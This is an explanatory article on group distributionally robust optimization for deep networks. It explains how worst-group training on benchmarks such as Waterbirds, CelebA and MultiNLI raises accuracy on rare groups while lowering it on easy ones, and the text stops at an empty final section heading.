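# Worst-group training of deep networks and its cost in accuracy on easy groups

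## Groups, average accuracy and what makes a group easy

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, trains a machine-learning model to do well on the part of the data it handles worst. Ordinary training aims for good performance on average, so the model can still do badly on parts of the data that are rarer or harder than others. Group DRO often raises accuracy on those parts, but it can also lower accuracy where ordinary training did well. The size of that drop, and whether anything could prevent it, depend partly on why the easy parts of the data were easy.

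### Training for the average

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each possible label $y$. These probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$, and a modern neural network has millions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and very large when it is close to 0.

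Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. It looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

That average is the training loss. The test loss is the same average over examples not used in training, and it is a better guide to how the model will perform in use.

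Average accuracy counts every example equally, so a group with few examples has little influence on it. For example, a test set of 1,000 photographs might have 950 from a large group and 50 from a small one. Classifier A gets 931 of the large group right (98%) and 20 of the small group (40%), for an average accuracy of 95.1%. Classifier B gets 912 of the large group right (96%) and 40 of the small group (80%), for an average of 95.2%. The averages are nearly identical, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, is 40% for A and 80% for B. Compared with A, B gets 20 more photographs right in the small group and 19 fewer in the large one.

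A group is any subset of the data defined in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group DRO in networks large enough to memorize their training data. They write each training example as a triplet $(x, y, g)$, where $g$ is the group. The model never receives $g$ at test time, so it cannot use $g$ to apply a different rule to each group.

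In the simplest case, each class is a group, so $g = y$. Hu and colleagues proposed group DRO in 2018 for this case, where class proportions differ between training and test data. But a model can have high accuracy on a class and still do badly on a subset of it, so most later work defines groups by combining the label with another attribute $a$ of the input. Two labels and two attribute values give four groups.

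### Three datasets and their shortcuts

Sagawa and colleagues set up three tests of this kind, and researchers still use them together, including in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Each test contains a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in most of the training data but fails in some groups. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) gives a common example in which most photographs of cows show green fields and most photographs of camels show desert. A model can tell the animals apart by the background, but it then fails on a cow standing on sand.

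Waterbirds is an artificial version of the same problem. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, which covers 200 species, and pasted them onto scenes of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds a land background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

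In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from darker hair, and the attribute is gender. The training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men. Only about 2% of the men are blond, so being a man almost rules out blond hair, but being a woman does not imply it, since non-blond women outnumber blond women three to one. Classes alone are too coarse to serve as groups, because women make up 94% of the blond class and a model could score well on that class while misclassifying most of the blond men.

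Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Crowdworkers tended to write contradictions with negation words, so the attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". About 76% of the hypotheses with such a word are contradictions, compared with a third of all hypotheses. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. *Mind the GAP* (2024) includes an example from this group in which the premise is that the postal service cost about $36 in 1988, and the hypothesis is that it cost citizens almost nothing.

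| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
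| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |

The image counts come from *SAGE* (2026) and the sentence counts from *Whitening Improves Robustness*. The two papers' counts for the two largest Waterbirds groups each differ by 12 images, but the combined total is the same.

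In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would have been too small to measure. They compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. A plain average over the test images would give the rare groups far more influence.

### Perfect fit and the generalization gap

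A large network can reach a perfect fit, where it classifies every training example correctly, including those in small groups, and its training loss approaches zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM networks trained to this point classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group of all three datasets, but only 41% to 66% of the test examples in the worst group. The training loss therefore does not reveal the poor test accuracy in the worst group. A network can use the background to classify most birds and memorize the few exceptions, but this does not help it classify a new waterbird on land.

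The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on a group's training data and its performance on new data from the same group. It varies widely between groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on Waterbirds with group DRO and kept it from fitting the training data perfectly. Its gap was 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest.

Regularization is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One form adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which grows as the parameters get larger. Networks are often trained with a mild penalty by default, but the usual $\lambda = 0.0001$ did not prevent a perfect fit here, and Sagawa and colleagues had to raise it to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Another form is early stopping. They ended training after one pass through the images, instead of 50 passes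 for CelebA or 300 for Waterbirds. A regularized model must make some errors on the training data, so it matters which groups those errors fall in.

### Few examples, complex patterns, noisy labels

A group is easy if ERM reaches a low loss on it, and hard otherwise. The hard groups in the table are all small, but a group can have a high loss for at least three reasons: it has few examples, the pattern that identifies its labels is complex, or many of its labels are wrong or inherently unpredictable.

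Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, make a similar separation exact. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. The expected error in group $g$ then splits into three terms:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. Bias comes from the difference between that best prediction and the typical prediction of the trained models, and variance comes from the scatter of individual models around their typical prediction. More examples reduce variance and a more flexible model reduces bias, but noise falls only if someone measures additional variables or corrects bad labels, and Chen and colleagues leave label errors aside. These terms match the three everyday reasons only loosely, since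 a complex pattern can raise both the bias and the number of examples needed to reduce the variance.

The distinction also shows in how networks behave. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, trained networks to a perfect fit on one half of a dataset, continued training on the other half alone, and recorded when the networks began to get examples from the first half wrong. The networks forgot deliberately mislabeled examples quickly and rare examples slowly, but continued to get examples from a complex group right. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the labels wrong, this forgetting time identified the mislabeled images with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Measures taken during the first round of training scored between 0.58 and 0.90. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021),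 in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, examined how many layers a network needs before its answer settles. The answer settled early and was nearly always wrong for held-out images that look like another class, including mislabeled ones. It settled late and varied between training runs for rare or unclear images.

A small simulation in *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) cleanly compares the effects of group size and label noise. Every example has two random features, and in all three groups the true label is 1 whenever the features' sum is positive. Two groups have 450 examples each and the third has 100, but the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. They then trained a linear classifier, which is too simple to memorize the flipped labels. The large noisy group had a higher loss than the other two throughout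 training, and group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with higher loss, ended up training on that group alone.

In the noisy group, the best strategy is to give 80% probability to the label that the rule predicts. The expected cross-entropy is then $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50$, not far below the 0.69 that results from giving each label 50%, and more data from the same source would not lower it. In the clean groups the same rule is always right, so the loss can fall toward zero, even with 100 examples. The small group is easy because its pattern is simple and the model can also learn it from the large groups. The large noisy group is hard only because of its labels, and only in training, since Piratla and colleagues left the test labels clean.

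Results on real data are similar, though less clear-cut. On MultiNLI the smallest group is entailment with negation, but the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral with negation, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained models on subsets of the Waterbirds images. With the number of images per group held fixed, worst-group accuracy was 64.0% for subsets of easy images and 52.2% for subsets of difficult ones. The number of images per group mattered about as much. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% for ordinary random subsets and 63.7% for random subsets with a better mix of groups.

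The 56 waterbirds on land are probably hard to classify because of the combination of their small number and a shortcut that gives the wrong answer for them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows that, in synthetic data with this structure, making a model larger raises its worst-group error. Removing the spurious feature eliminates this harm even though the minority groups are just as small, because they are no longer exceptions to a rule that works for the other groups.

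Waterbirds has some label noise. About 4% of the species labels in CUB are wrong, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). Some land birds also appear to be labelled as waterbirds. The seabird list in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021), which draws on Waterbirds, includes the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee, all land birds, and a species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the same three as "water". The likely cause is a careless text match for "tern", a listed waterbird whose name appears within "Western" and "Eastern". CUB averages about 30 training photographs per species, and a fifth are set aside for validation, so some 70 of the 1,113 "waterbirds" in the training set would be land birds. Most of them would have a water background, which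 would then be the only thing in the picture that agrees with the label. The group labels are also imperfect. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows "water" backgrounds full of sand and heavy vegetation.

Noise limits how low a group's loss can go, so a model with equal losses on two groups may not serve them equally well. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) therefore measures each group by its excess loss, the loss minus the lowest loss that the same kind of model could reach on that group. The subtraction doesn't affect ERM, because it shifts the average loss by a constant, but it can change which model is chosen by a method that compares groups. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with two groups, unequal noise and two candidate models.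 The model with the lower worst-group loss has an excess loss of 0.21 on one group, while the other model's excess loss is at most 0.03 on either group. The paper also gives an example in which choosing by raw worst-group loss is arguably better.

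## How worst-group training sets its weights

Group DRO minimizes the largest average loss of any group. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, and $m$ for the number of groups. The group DRO model is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

ERM's objective is also a combination of group losses, because the average loss over all $n$ examples equals $\sum_g (n_g/n)\,L_g(\theta)$. Each group's weight is its share of the data. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land have a weight of 73% and waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%.

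### The worst group and the worst mixture

The maximum is awkward to work with directly. Only the worst group affects it, and a small change in the parameters can make a different group the worst. Sagawa and colleagues use an equivalent form in which every group has a weight $q_g$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\max_{g} L_g(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

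The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. For two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give an average of 0.24, equal weights give 0.6, and putting all the weight on the second group gives 1.0.

The weights can also represent each group's share of a test population. If a model's expected loss is at most 0.3 in every group, it is also at most 0.3 on any mixture of those groups. The method is called "distributionally robust" because it trains the model for a whole set of test distributions instead of one.

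The set contains only changes in the groups' proportions, so the examples within each group must resemble those in training. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, deliberately broke this condition by rearranging CelebA so that no blond men wore glasses in the training set and all of them did in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, compared with about 85% on the usual test set with strong regularization.

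### Why the weights belong to groups

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2018) explains why worst-group training needs groups. Earlier methods looked for the model with the lowest loss under the worst possible reweighting of individual training examples, within a limit on the total change. Hu and colleagues proved that, for classification, this tends to produce the classifier that is best for the original training distribution.

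Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the adversary may at most double an example's weight. A model with 5 errors in 100 examples then has a worst-case error of 10%, and a model with 8 errors has a worst-case error of 16%. The adversary always moves weight to the errors, wherever they are, so the model with fewer errors also has the lower worst-case error. For cross-entropy and similar losses, Hu and colleagues proved a comparable result for a learner with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model.

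Groups change this because all members of a group must gain or lose weight together. Five errors in a group of ten examples give that group an error rate of 50%, while five errors spread evenly over 100 examples give every group an error rate of about 5%. Hu and colleagues therefore added assumptions about the structure of the shift, which led them to group DRO with classes as the groups.

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text from different sources. They trained a language model on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% news. Its perplexity on reviews, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, was 43, compared with 32 for a model trained on reviews alone. Their method automatically sorts sentences into topics and minimizes the loss on the worst mixture of topics, but no topic's share of that mixture may exceed $1/\alpha$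 times its share of the training data. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a topic that makes up 10% of the data can count for at most 50%. Once $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest topic's share, the limit has no effect, and the worst mixture is the single worst topic, as in group DRO.

Oren and colleagues also had to deal with topics that are inherently less predictable, because with the raw loss their method concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. For each topic, they fitted a simple model that predicts each word from the one before, and subtracted its loss as a baseline. The difference is a rough version of the excess loss. Using it, their method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues' version of group DRO has no such baseline, so noisy labels can keep a group's weight high.

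### The weight update, step by step

Finding the exact worst group would require a pass through all the data before every change to the model. Sagawa and colleagues instead adjust the weights and the model in turn, one small step at a time. In its simplest form, each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same chance for every group, and then an example from it. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
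2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a step size chosen in advance.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that reduces the example's loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is a second step size and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient.

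In practice, Sagawa and colleagues process a batch of 128 images or 32 sentence pairs at each step. The weights add almost no computation, and the time for a pass through the data differs by less than 5% from ordinary training (ERM). They also report that the method needs about as many iterations as ERM.

Oren and colleagues' method recalculates the weights from scratch at each update. It ranks the topics by their average loss so far, gives the worst ones the largest share allowed, and sets the rest to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Their own method multiplies the weights, which changes them gradually, and no group's weight reaches exactly zero.

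The weights can move quickly. Suppose two groups have losses that stay at 0.2 and 1.0, the weights start out equal, and the step size is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that both groups get an update at every step. Each step multiplies the easy group's weight by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$ and the hard group's by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.649$. After the first step the products are 0.553 and 0.824. Dividing by their sum, 1.377, gives weights of 0.40 and 0.60.

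| Steps | Weight of easy group (loss 0.2) | Weight of hard group (loss 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Each step multiplies the ratio of the hard group's weight to the easy group's by $e^{0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 1.49$. After ten steps the ratio is about 55 to 1, even though the hard group's loss is only five times as large. A constant difference in loss, however small, would eventually move nearly all the weight to the group with the higher loss.

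In real training, the losses change as the model learns. Suppose the hard group's loss falls by 0.1 after each step, from 1.0 to 0.2, while the easy group's loss stays at 0.2. The hard group's weight then rises more and more slowly and levels off at 0.86 after eight steps, when the two losses are equal.

It does not go back to 0.50 at that point, because the weights depend on the whole history of losses. If the weights start out equal and all groups get an update at every step, a group's weight after $t$ steps is proportional to

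$$\exp\!\Big(\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} L_g^{(s)}\Big)$$

where $L_g^{(s)}$ is its loss at step $s$. The hard group's weight falls only once the easy group has the higher loss. If the easy group's loss rose to 0.4 because the model was neglecting it, ten more steps would bring the hard group's weight down from 0.86 to 0.69. With a suitable step size, the weights can settle where the groups that still have weight have about the same loss. Any group with a lower loss than these gradually loses its influence. If all the losses approach zero, the multipliers approach 1 and the weights stop changing.

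Group DRO differs from ERM even before the weights adapt. With equal starting weights, each of the four Waterbirds groups has a quarter of the influence on the model. That is about 21 times the share that the 56 waterbirds on land have under ERM, and about a third of the share that landbirds on land have. Each photograph of a waterbird on land has 62 times as much influence as one of a landbird on land. The equal weights therefore strongly upweight small groups from the start, and the updates then shift weight toward whichever groups have the highest losses.

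### What the convergence guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex. The graph of a convex loss curves upward like a bowl, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Cross-entropy is convex for a linear classifier. For $T$ steps, the expected distance from the best worst-group loss is at most

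$$m\sqrt{40\,\big(R^2 S^2 + K^2 \ln m\big)/T}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the parameters, $S$ the steepness of the loss and $K$ the loss itself. Halving the distance takes four times as many steps. The bound is also loose. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, it takes about 153,000 steps to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

The guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, but people normally use the final parameters or the best checkpoint. It also assumes a fresh sample from the group at each step. If the algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the guarantee covers the worst-group loss on that set but not the generalization gap.

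The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to the networks for which Sagawa and colleagues designed the method. The guarantees that exist for non-convex problems of this kind are weaker. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) compares recent ones and adds its own. The usual target is a nearly stationary point, where the gradients are close to zero except for any parts that push against the limits on the parameters and weights. At such a point, a small change to the model barely reduces the weighted loss, and a small change to the weights barely raises it. The worst-group loss there can still be much higher than at some other setting of the parameters.

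Even this can take many gradient evaluations. For losses that are smooth but non-convex in the model, one method in Khan and Xu's comparison needs a number of evaluations proportional to $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^4$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore requires 16 times as many evaluations. That method is also more elaborate than the four steps above. The case for using the simple algorithm on deep networks thus rests on experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, who found that it behaved well on their networks.

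### Adjusting for group size

Group DRO equalizes training losses, but a small group usually has a larger generalization gap. If a small group and a large one have the same training loss, the small one will probably have the higher test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

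The constant $C$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Whole numbers from 0 to 5 were tried, and the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is kept out of training for such decisions, was chosen. The square root comes from statistical theory, where bounds on the generalization gap often shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

On Waterbirds the best value was $C = 2$. The adjustment is then $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.27$ for waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498} \approx 0.03$ for landbirds on land, so the two adjusted losses are equal when the training loss on waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower than on landbirds on land. The smallest CelebA group is much larger, with 1,387 images, so with the same $C$ the adjustments for the smallest and largest groups would differ by only about 0.05.

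The term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ does not depend on the parameters, so it has no gradient and would make no difference to ERM. In group DRO, it affects training by changing which group counts as the worst, and so which weights grow. It also stays the same size as the losses shrink. Even if the model had zero loss on every Waterbirds group, the weights would keep shifting toward waterbirds on land, the smallest group. The method can therefore put more weight on a small group that already has a low training loss, which can hurt larger groups if $C$ is too high.

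The formula depends only on a group's size. A small group with a simple pattern gets the same adjustment as an equally small group with a complex one, even if the model generalizes well on the first. Label noise doesn't change the adjustment either.

### Fixed weights instead of adaptive ones

Importance weighting is an older and simpler approach. The user sets a weight $w_g$ for each group before training, and the model minimizes

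$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. The most common choice makes $w_g$ inversely proportional to the group's size, so that every group has the same total influence. Sampling each group equally often has the same effect on average, and this is how Sagawa and colleagues implemented the comparison method in their experiments.

Fixed weights of this kind prepare the model for one mixture of groups and do not depend on which groups are hard. In the simulation by Piratla and colleagues, where group DRO concentrated on the noisy group, equal influence would give each of the three groups a third of the total weight. Upweighting would have helped the small group, even though it was easy, without concentrating on the noisy group.

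For convex losses, some set of fixed weights can do the job of group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is continuous and convex, and the sets of allowed parameters and mixtures are convex, closed and bounded, there is a mixture $q^*$ for which the group DRO model also minimizes the ordinary weighted loss. The proof relies on the fact that the order of the minimum and the maximum makes no difference under these conditions:

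$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_q \min_\theta \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The best model and the worst mixture then form a saddle point, which means that no other mixture gives that model a higher loss and no other model has a lower loss on that mixture.

For example, a model might have a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and losses of $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$ on two groups. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at $\theta = 2/3$, where both are 0.44. Fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give this same model, while equal weights give $\theta = 0.8$, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Suitable weights exist, but they depend on how each loss changes with the parameter, which can't be determined from the group sizes. Finding them means solving a problem equivalent to group DRO. The theorem also guarantees only that the group DRO model is one of the minimizers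 of the weighted loss, so other minimizers may have a higher worst-group loss.

If the loss is not convex, there may be no fixed weights that lead to the setting with the lowest worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter. The best setting has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to one of two other settings, each with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

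The following numbers fit their example. Setting A has a loss of 0 on the first point and 1.0 on the second, setting B has the reverse, and a compromise between them has 0.6 on both. With equal weights, A and B each have an average loss of 0.5, and shifting weight toward either point lowers the average for one of them. The compromise has an average of 0.6 whatever the weights, so minimizing the weighted average never selects it. If the losses were convex, the setting halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, so 0.6 on both would not be the best compromise.

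The example concerns the exact minimum of the weighted loss, so it is less clear how much it matters for real networks, where gradient descent may stop at a stationary point that is not the minimum. Sagawa and colleagues note that, under some regularity conditions, there are fixed weights for which the group DRO model is at least a stationary point. If the weights and the model both converge during group DRO training, the final model is a stationary point of the loss with the final weights held fixed. The example therefore rules out a general equivalence, but it does not show that well-chosen fixed weights would do worse on a particular network.

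### Learning how strongly to reweight

Upweighting gives all groups equal weight, while the group DRO objective allows all the weight to go to one group. A penalty on unequal weights makes it possible to choose something in between:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \; \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_g \Big(q_g - \frac{1}{m}\Big)^2$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is group DRO, and as $\gamma$ grows the weights approach equal values. In the two-group example with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the hard group's weight is $0.5 + 0.4/\gamma$, capped at 1. This gives 0.60 for $\gamma = 4$, 0.90 for $\gamma = 1$, and 1 for $\gamma$ of 0.8 or less. These weights depend only on the current losses, so they become equal again as soon as the losses do.

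Researchers usually choose $\gamma$ by training a model for each of several values and keeping the one with the lowest worst-group loss on validation data. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems*, instead learn $\gamma$ during a single training run. Their method is "bilevel" because it nests one optimization problem inside another. They split the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into a prediction. The inner problem trains the final layer on the training data with the penalized objective above. The outer problem adjusts $\gamma$ and the feature extractor to reduce the worst-group loss on the validation data. The split keeps the inner problem convex in the final layer's parameters, as their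 theory requires.

The method was compared with group DRO on the standard versions of CelebA and Waterbirds, each with a weak and a strong penalty on the size of the parameters. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Parameter penalty | Worst group: group DRO | Worst group: bilevel | Average: group DRO | Average: bilevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | weak (0.0001) | 42.0 | 86.1 | 94.8 | 91.1 |
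| CelebA | strong (0.1) | 85.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Waterbirds | weak (0.0001) | 76.5 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 90.1 |
| Waterbirds | strong (1.0) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |

The largest gain is on CelebA with the weak penalty, where group DRO can fit its training data perfectly and its weights then have little effect. With the strong penalty, the bilevel method gains only 2 to 3 points on the worst group. The method's average accuracy is 3 to 7 points lower than group DRO's in every row, although Shen, He and colleagues describe the two as close.

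The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of learning $\gamma$. Group DRO uses the validation data only to choose settings, while the bilevel method uses it to train most of the network. This is a considerable advantage on Waterbirds, where the standard validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. Part of the improvement may come from training on more balanced data.

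Later experiments by Shen, Lin and Wang suggest that learning the settings is mainly a convenience. They extended the bilevel method to guard against changes within groups by training the final layer on slightly altered versions of the extracted features. This adds another setting, the size of the alterations. On the CelebA test with glasses, worst-group accuracy was 82.8% when the method learned both settings and 82.1% when the researchers searched over fixed values, a difference well within the variation between runs. Group DRO reached 59.2%, so most of the improvement over it does not depend on learning the settings.

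The time saved also varies. Shen, Lin and Wang compared their extended method with an earlier single-level method that also guards against changes within groups. One run of the extended method on CelebA took 129 seconds, compared with 3,145 for the earlier method. On a dataset of colored digits, the extended method was slower, taking 6,674 seconds compared with 405. That is about as long as running the earlier method with all 16 combinations of settings that they tried.

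## What worst-group training gains, and what easy groups lose

On the three standard datasets, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points compared with ERM and lowers average accuracy by 1 to 4 points, because accuracy falls on the larger groups. In other experiments, the drop in accuracy on easy groups has ranged from almost nothing to more than 25 points. The size of the drop depends on how many examples the hard groups have, how strongly training favors them, and how difficult the task is without the shortcut.

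### The tuned comparison

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting and group DRO after tuning each separately. They tried several strengths of the parameter penalty on the image datasets, and on all three datasets they kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. For group DRO on images, they also tuned the size adjustment, but only at one penalty strength, to limit its advantage from extra tuning. The figures are test accuracies in percent, with the change from ERM in parentheses.

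| Dataset | Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| | upweighting | 95.1 (−1.9) | 88.0 (+24.3) |
| | group DRO | 93.5 (−3.5) | 91.4 (+27.7) |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| | upweighting | 92.9 (−2.0) | 83.3 (+35.5) |
| | group DRO | 92.9 (−2.0) | 88.9 (+41.1) |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| | upweighting | 81.2 (−1.6) | 64.8 (−1.6) |
| | group DRO | 81.4 (−1.4) | 77.7 (+11.3) |

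On the image datasets, upweighting alone achieves more than 85% of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy. The remaining difference is uncertain. Judging by the published margins of error, CelebA's worst group has only about 180 test photographs, so group DRO's 5.6-point lead over upweighting is about ten photographs. On Waterbirds, group DRO gains 3.4 points more than upweighting on the worst group but loses another 1.6 points of average accuracy.

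### Working out which groups lose

The table has no separate figures for the easy groups, but the averages contain some information about them. On Waterbirds, the average weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data:

$$\text{average} = 0.730\,a_1 + 0.220\,a_2 + 0.038\,a_3 + 0.012\,a_4$$

Here $a_1$ is the accuracy on landbirds on land, $a_2$ on waterbirds on water, $a_3$ on landbirds on water and $a_4$ on waterbirds on land. If waterbirds on land were the worst group under ERM, their accuracy rose by at least 27.7 points, which adds only about 0.3 points to the average because the group has a small weight. The average still fell by 3.5 points, so the other groups must have lowered it by about 3.8. If accuracy on landbirds on water did not fall, the two common groups lost about 4 points on average.

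For the largest group, landbirds on land, the published figures imply a loss even without those assumptions. This group is easy because it is large and its backgrounds agree with its labels. Even if ERM did as well as possible on the other groups, its average accuracy of 97.0% requires at least 96.5% on this one. Under group DRO, accuracy was at least 91.4% on every group and 93.5% on average, so it was at most 94.3% on landbirds on land. The group's error rate therefore rose from at most 3.5% to at least 5.7%.

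On CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training data, and their gain adds about 0.35 points to the average. If the test set has similar proportions, the other three groups together lost at least 2.4 points. The average does not show how this loss was split among them. If accuracy on blond women stayed the same, the two non-blond groups lost about 2.8 points. On MultiNLI, similar arithmetic suggests a loss of roughly 1.5 points in the larger groups under group DRO.

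### Favoring small groups more strongly

Much of the drop in easy-group accuracy on Waterbirds seems to come from the size adjustment, the term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ that makes group DRO give more weight to small groups. Sagawa and colleagues measured its effect on models trained with a strong parameter penalty.

| Dataset | Size adjustment | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | without | 96.6 | 84.6 |
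| | with | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| CelebA | without | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| | with | 93.4 | 87.8 |

Without the adjustment, group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 0.4 points below the tuned ERM model's. The adjustment lowered it by another 2.9 points, or 290 more errors overall on 10,000 photographs with the groups in the same proportions as in training. About 117 of those photographs would show waterbirds on land, the group that limited worst-group accuracy, and the adjusted model would classify between 7 and 18 more of them correctly. This tradeoff would look much better in a population where waterbirds on land were common.

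On Waterbirds, the chosen value of $C=2$ brought the four groups' validation accuracies close together. With no adjustment, waterbirds on land lagged behind. Setting $C=4$ overcompensated, improving accuracy on small groups at the expense of large ones such as landbirds on land. At that setting, group DRO treats the largest and smallest groups as performing equally badly when the largest group's training loss is 0.47 higher. If the smallest group's loss were zero, a loss of 0.47 on the largest group, landbirds on land, would correspond to a probability of only 63% for the correct label on a typical image.

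The adjustment changed little on CelebA, because even the smallest group is fairly large and the strong penalty had already made the groups' generalization gaps more equal.

### When upweighting hurts both figures

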